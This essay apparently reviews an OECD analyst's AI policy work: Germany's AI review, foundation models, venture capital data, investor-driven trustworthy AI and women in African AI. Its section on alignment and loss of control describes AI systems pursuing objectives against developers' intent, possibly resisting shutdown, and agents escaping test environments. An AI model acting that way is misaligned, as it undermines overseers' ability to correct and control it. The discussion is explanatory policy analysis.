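In 2024 the OECD published its review of Germany's AI policies, at the invitation of three federal ministries. According to the acknowledgements, Caira was a lead author of chapter 4, with Lucia Russo and Noah Oder, and of chapter 9, with Kirnberger.

The acknowledgements give only the chapters' numbers, but the review's structure makes their subjects fairly clear. The review has six main themes, starting with minds, research, and transfer and applications, followed by three "spotlights" on particular sectors. If the themes start in chapter 2, chapter 4 is on transfer and applications, meaning how AI gets from research into business. Chapter 9 is almost certainly the spotlight on environmental sustainability, given Kirnberger's speciality. The findings below come from the OECD's opening chapter, which summarises the whole review and has no named lead author, so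 they may not be Caira's own conclusions.

The OECD found that Germany was much better at AI research than at using the results. German companies were adopting AI more slowly than those in Europe's leading countries, and manufacturing, a mainstay of the economy, was behind other sectors. Many firms did not understand what AI could do for them, or saw little need to change after a decade of growth. Start-ups had trouble raising venture capital and might move abroad. The OECD's blog post on the review recommends targeted government financing, reassessing the legal framework for institutions that collect capital, and procurement rules that make it easier for public bodies to buy from AI start-ups.

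Computing power was one of Germany's strengths. It had many supercomputers that could train AI models, while most other European countries had too little AI compute. But the OECD did not know how many people could use these machines. It recommended that Germany assess its AI compute and open part of it to start-ups and smaller companies. Access to compute is also a recurring concern in the blueprint.

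The OECD thought Germany was unusually well placed to develop sustainable AI because it had strong communities in both AI and sustainability. It suggested that the government fund research on AI for sustainability and give industry incentives to adopt environmentally friendly AI, which could help cut emissions from energy, transport, industry and agriculture. It also listed AI's growing use of computing power as a threat, and called for measurement standards and better data on energy, water and other resources. Missing standards and data were the first two gaps identified in the 2022 report.

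## The future of AI and investment in trustworthy AI

Unlike the compute and environment reports, "The future of artificial intelligence" has Caira as its only named author. It is the second chapter of the *OECD Digital Economy Outlook* (Umana Dajud, Benoit and colleagues, 2024), which lists six colleagues who gave input, including Luis Aranda and Karine Perset. Government delegates commented on the volume, and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee cleared its content in December 2023 and January 2024.

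### How AI became more general

The technical discussion in the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) focuses on foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Most earlier AI systems were "narrow", each doing one job in one setting. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a design that lets a model process the words of a text in parallel and learn how each depends on the others. Developers could then build much larger models. By 2022 a single Google DeepMind system, Gato, could stack blocks with a robot arm, play video games, caption images and chat.

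Foundation models make AI cheaper for small companies, which can adapt a finished model to a task such as handling insurance claims without paying for the original training. But a small company that does this relies on one of the few companies that can afford such training, and that company may not disclose what data it used.

Caira also covers the debate over whether AI models would keep improving as they grew. Researchers had found "scaling laws", approximate patterns in which performance improves as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the numerical weights that define a model). Sceptics replied that data might run out within a few years. Some also argued that language models cannot reason, and so might never be completely accurate.

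The claim that AI systems cannot reason now looks wrong, since they write proofs of long-open mathematical problems that software can check line by line. The claim about accuracy has held up better, since models still make mistakes. The chapter was right that AI would keep depending on computing infrastructure, as the investment figures below show.

### Expected benefits and risks

The chapter lists AI's main benefits as higher productivity, faster science, personal tutoring and better health care. Most of the evidence for them consists of forecasts, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years.

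Some of the risks had already caused harm. Facial recognition errors had led to wrongful arrests, mostly in communities of colour, and press reports of incidents involving generative AI had risen steeply since 2022. The chapter also covers disinformation, biased outputs, privacy, copyright, the loss of highly paid jobs, and unreliable AI in places such as nuclear plants. One less familiar risk is "model collapse", in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse over time. This could become a problem for everyone if such text fills the internet, where developers collect much of their training data.

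For possible solutions, the chapter draws on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. At the group's first meeting, the secretariat described a possible questionnaire to help set priorities and inform OECD research, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). The OECD went on to identify nearly 70 potential solutions, and the experts it surveyed agreed on the most important:

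- liability rules for harm that AI causes
- a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI
- research on testing AI systems and preventing accidents
- bans on certain uses or outputs
- controlled training and release of high-risk systems

Moratoriums on advanced AI had less support.

### How countries were applying the Principles

By early 2024, 46 countries had adhered to the OECD AI Principles, and the Observatory listed over 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. More than 354 of these concerned guidance or regulation. The European Union, Canada and Brazil were working on rules for AI across the whole economy, while Britain and the United States preferred to regulate it sector by sector. Singapore had a voluntary toolkit for checking an AI system against its developer's claims.

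These counts measure how active governments were, not whether AI had become more trustworthy. A binding law and a research grant can each count as one initiative. The best evidence of the OECD's influence is that its definition of an AI system informed the one in the EU's AI Act. According to the chapter, laws take time, and large technology companies often set the rules in practice before any law applies.

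### Alignment, loss of control and AGI

Alignment means making sure an AI system behaves consistently with human preferences, values and intent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the OECD chapter calls "a controversial concept", means machines with at least human-level intelligence across a broad range of contexts.

The chapter's account of the warning has three parts:

1. An AI system can pursue its objective in a way that its developers did not want. If a social media company tells a system to increase engagement, the system may promote extreme articles because they keep people reading.
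2. A system can develop subgoals that conflict with the purpose behind its objective. Some experts argue that a machine could even resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task.
3. If highly capable systems learned to improve themselves, events could move too fast for people to stay in control.

The chapter then gives the objections. AGI, which it describes as the level of capability thought necessary for such scenarios, is hypothetical and might be so difficult to achieve that worrying about misalignment now is premature. The field has few peer-reviewed articles and no agreed definitions. Finally, many risks do not require AGI, so some experts think focusing on it distracts from nearer dangers.

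Most of these objections apply to the third part of the warning but not the first, since the social media example doesn't require anything close to AGI. The argument about distraction concerns priorities, so it could be correct even if the long-term danger is real. It is a weak argument against research that helps with both present and long-term problems, such as testing whether today's models do what their operators intend.

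In the 2023 survey, some experts rated loss of control among the most important risks and others rated it among the least important. They agreed more about alignment, and ranked the lack of robust methods for it among the most important future risks. These answers are compatible, since someone can believe that alignment is unsolved and still doubt that people will lose control of AI. The chapter does not give the number of respondents or the spread of their answers, so readers cannot tell how evenly they split.

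This balance reveals very little about Caira's own view. It shows that she thought governments should understand the dispute and that she was willing to set out both sides under her own name, but a text for 38 member governments would probably need this kind of balance whatever its author believed. The chapter attributes the claims about losing control to "some experts", but states without attribution that assurances of safety had not kept up with AI's capabilities. This is a small hint that she was concerned about existing systems and uncommitted on AGI, although a reviewer or delegate may have influenced the wording.

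Loss of control is no longer a question only for AGI. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post from December 2026, starts from recent incidents in which autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments. These failures of control fell far short of the permanent loss that some experts fear. Other OECD work has moved in the same direction. According to DataGuidance, an OECD paper on AI's future lists unexpected harms from misalignment among the risks and sets out 66 possible policy approaches. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* maps four scenarios.

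### Venture capital in AI

According to the 2024 chapter, annual venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose from $31 billion in 2015 to $98 billion in 2023. Generative AI's share of that money grew from 1% in 2022 to 18.2% in 2023, largely because Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

These figures are now out of date even for the years they cover. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a brief published in February 2026, uses revised data. The data provider, Preqin, often adds deals retroactively and has changed its methods.

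| Venture capital | OECD chapter, 2024 | OECD brief, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI firms, 2021 | $213 billion | $257.3 billion |
| All AI firms, 2023 | $98 billion | $123.6 billion |
| Generative AI, 2022 | $1.3 billion (1% of AI total) | $2.8 billion (2%) |
| Generative AI, 2023 | $17.8 billion (18.2%) | $15.3 billion (12%) |
| All AI firms, 2025 | – | $258.7 billion |
| Generative AI, 2025 | – | $35.3 billion (14%) |

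AI firms received 61% of all venture capital in 2025, up from 30% in 2022. The 18.2% figure is generative AI's share of AI investment, so its 2025 counterpart is 14%, not 61%.

The 61% also makes AI investment seem to have grown more since the last boom than it has. AI firms received almost exactly the same amount in 2025 as in 2021, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, total venture capital fell by about 47%, to $427.1 billion, so investment in everything except AI fell from roughly $550 billion to $168 billion. But AI investment did more than double between 2023 and 2025.

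Much AI investment goes to a few companies. Deals of over $100 million made up about 73% of its value in 2025, and the five largest totaled nearly $63 billion. The median deal was $5 million. Firms in IT infrastructure and hosting, a category that includes model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral, received $109.3 billion.

AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone* cites a different estimate, from the data company Crunchbase, that puts AI's share for 2025 at about 50%, and reports a share of 80% for the first quarter of 2026. The two 2025 figures probably differ because the analysts define an AI company differently, so a gap of a few points between sources means little.

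### The case for investing in trustworthy AI

The February brief suggested studying whether investors consider trustworthiness when they choose AI companies. Caira addressed the subject on 12 October 2026 in an OECD blog post, *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* She is listed first among its four authors, but was listed last on the two earlier posts on her profile. All three posts express the authors' own opinions.

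Her co-authors all work on responsible investment. Laurie Fitzjohn-Sykes advises Omidyar Network on engaging investors and directs the Investor AI Resource Hub, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Laurie Fitzjohn-Sykes*. Paul Fehlinger is a senior director at Project Liberty Institute, and Sophie Walker leads responsible AI at EQT, a large private investment firm. They know the subject well but also have a professional interest in persuading investors that it matters.

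Their argument is a cycle:

1. People who trust AI systems are more likely to use them.
2. Wider use creates larger markets and stronger incentives to innovate.
3. Innovation attracts investment.
4. Investors can reward companies whose systems are safer, more accountable and more transparent, which gives people more reason to trust AI.

According to the paper, the cycle is incomplete because investors have no common language, disclosure framework or set of comparable indicators, so they cannot easily tell which companies manage risks well and which only promise to.

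The post draws on a meeting of the GPAI Expert Group on Trustworthy AI Investment on 11 June 2026. Sara Rendtorff-Smith chaired the meeting, and all three of Caira's co-authors spoke. Project Liberty Institute (2026) reports that the OECD and GPAI were considering how to turn the OECD AI Principles and newer standards into practical guidance for investors. According to the post, the group aims to examine how investors can advance trustworthy AI by making governance and accountability part of their work.

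According to OECD profiles, the group's members include Elham Tabassi, who guided the development of the US government's AI Risk Management Framework; Maylis Berviller, who represents business federations; Jerome Nicolai, who works at Omidyar Network; and Carl Magnusson, a financial economist at the OECD. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), expert groups are advisory and cannot issue official guidance, so any advice the group writes for investors will not be OECD policy unless an official body adopts it.

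### Does trust attract investment?

The first link, from trust to use, is plausible. The OECD also relies on it in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, which uses survey data on public trust to help governments anticipate resistance to AI. But people also use systems they do not trust. An employee may have to use whatever software the company buys, and a customer may have no other way to reach an airline.

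Distrust can also hurt AI companies without reducing the number of users. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) reports that the American public turned against the AI industry in 2026. New York State paused data centre development for a year, and more than 500 municipalities blocked or restricted it. This supports the idea that trust matters to investors, but the harm here comes from local politics rather than the loss of customers described in the post.

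The evidence that AI use attracts investment is better. After ChatGPT became popular, venture capital for generative AI rose more than fivefold in a year, according to the OECD's revised figures. But Microsoft accounted for much of that rise, and total investment in AI was well below its 2021 peak. Interest rates and fashion also affect venture capital.

The last step in the argument, from investment to safer companies, is the weakest. AI's share of venture capital doubled between 2022 and 2025, when, according to the paper, investors had no consistent way to assess trustworthiness. So capital can flow to AI firms whether or not they are trustworthy. The money may still have gone to the safer firms, but nobody could show that without the missing indicators of trustworthiness.

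Much investment in listed companies is also automatic. Seven large technology companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index, according to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026). Funds that track the index buy these companies' shares in proportion to their size, whatever the fund managers think of the companies' safety practices. Caldecott adds that few investors have worked out what they believe about AI.

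Project Liberty Institute reports that nine in ten venture capital firms in a survey saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI. The institute helped lead the wider project, and firms can say yes in a survey without committing any money. The finding would be more convincing if investors had paid more for a company because of its safety record, or turned down a profitable one because it had none.

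Most of the money invested in AI is in very large deals, so a few investors could do a lot to make AI more trustworthy by requiring, for example, an outside audit before they pay. But a company with many willing investors can take money from those who ask for less.

### Are shared indicators the missing piece?

Investors already have frameworks for responsible AI. The World Economic Forum (2024) and CPP Investments Insights Institute published a playbook on the subject for investors. The OECD has since issued its own due diligence guidance for AI, which applies a six-step process for dealing with harms. In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, OECD Watch welcomes that approach but criticises the final text for failing to identify many of AI's risks. The OECD also runs a voluntary reporting framework for developers of advanced AI, and its *Governing agentic AI* uses that framework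 to examine how organisations govern AI agents.

Still, none of these is a common standard. The OECD's *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses* acknowledges that the surge in frameworks is complicating things for companies. Another framework would help only if investors used it in place of several others.

Basic disclosure is also rare. In a study reported in Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 44% of companies disclosed an AI strategy, but only 13% publicly committed to a recognised governance framework and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. Investors could already compare companies on such measures, although most companies would have nothing to report.

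Even with full disclosure, indicators might measure paperwork instead of safety. Suppose two developers publish the same safety policy, but when their models fail a test, one cancels its launch and the other launches anyway. An indicator that checks for a published policy would give them the same score. To tell them apart, investors would need reliable tests and evidence of what each company did with the results. The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* treats AI testing as unfinished work.

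Sustainalytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Real Test of Trust* compares Anthropic and OpenAI on six investor signals as both prepare to go public, and draws on how each handled an incident in 2026. This kind of comparison works for two companies under constant scrutiny, but it would be much harder for the thousands of small start-ups that venture capitalists fund, because most have no public record to examine.

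### Women and AI in Africa

The OECD's *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* (2024), which Caira and six co-authors published for International Women's Day, also discusses access to capital. It reports on a panel at an OECD-African Union dialogue, where Linda Bonyo of The Lawyers' Hub said that raising money was one of the hardest things for African women starting AI companies. The post calls for deliberate policies to remove barriers to women's participation and leadership in AI. Speakers suggested teaching girls about AI from primary school, helping women with travel and visas, preventing bias from the start of development, and bringing more African women into the OECD's expert groups. The post mostly quotes the panel, so it is better evidence of the speakers' views than of Caira's. Progress since then appears limited. According to ECDPM's *Why gender-inclusive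 AI matters for Africa*, the African Union's AI strategy does not adequately embed gender equality.
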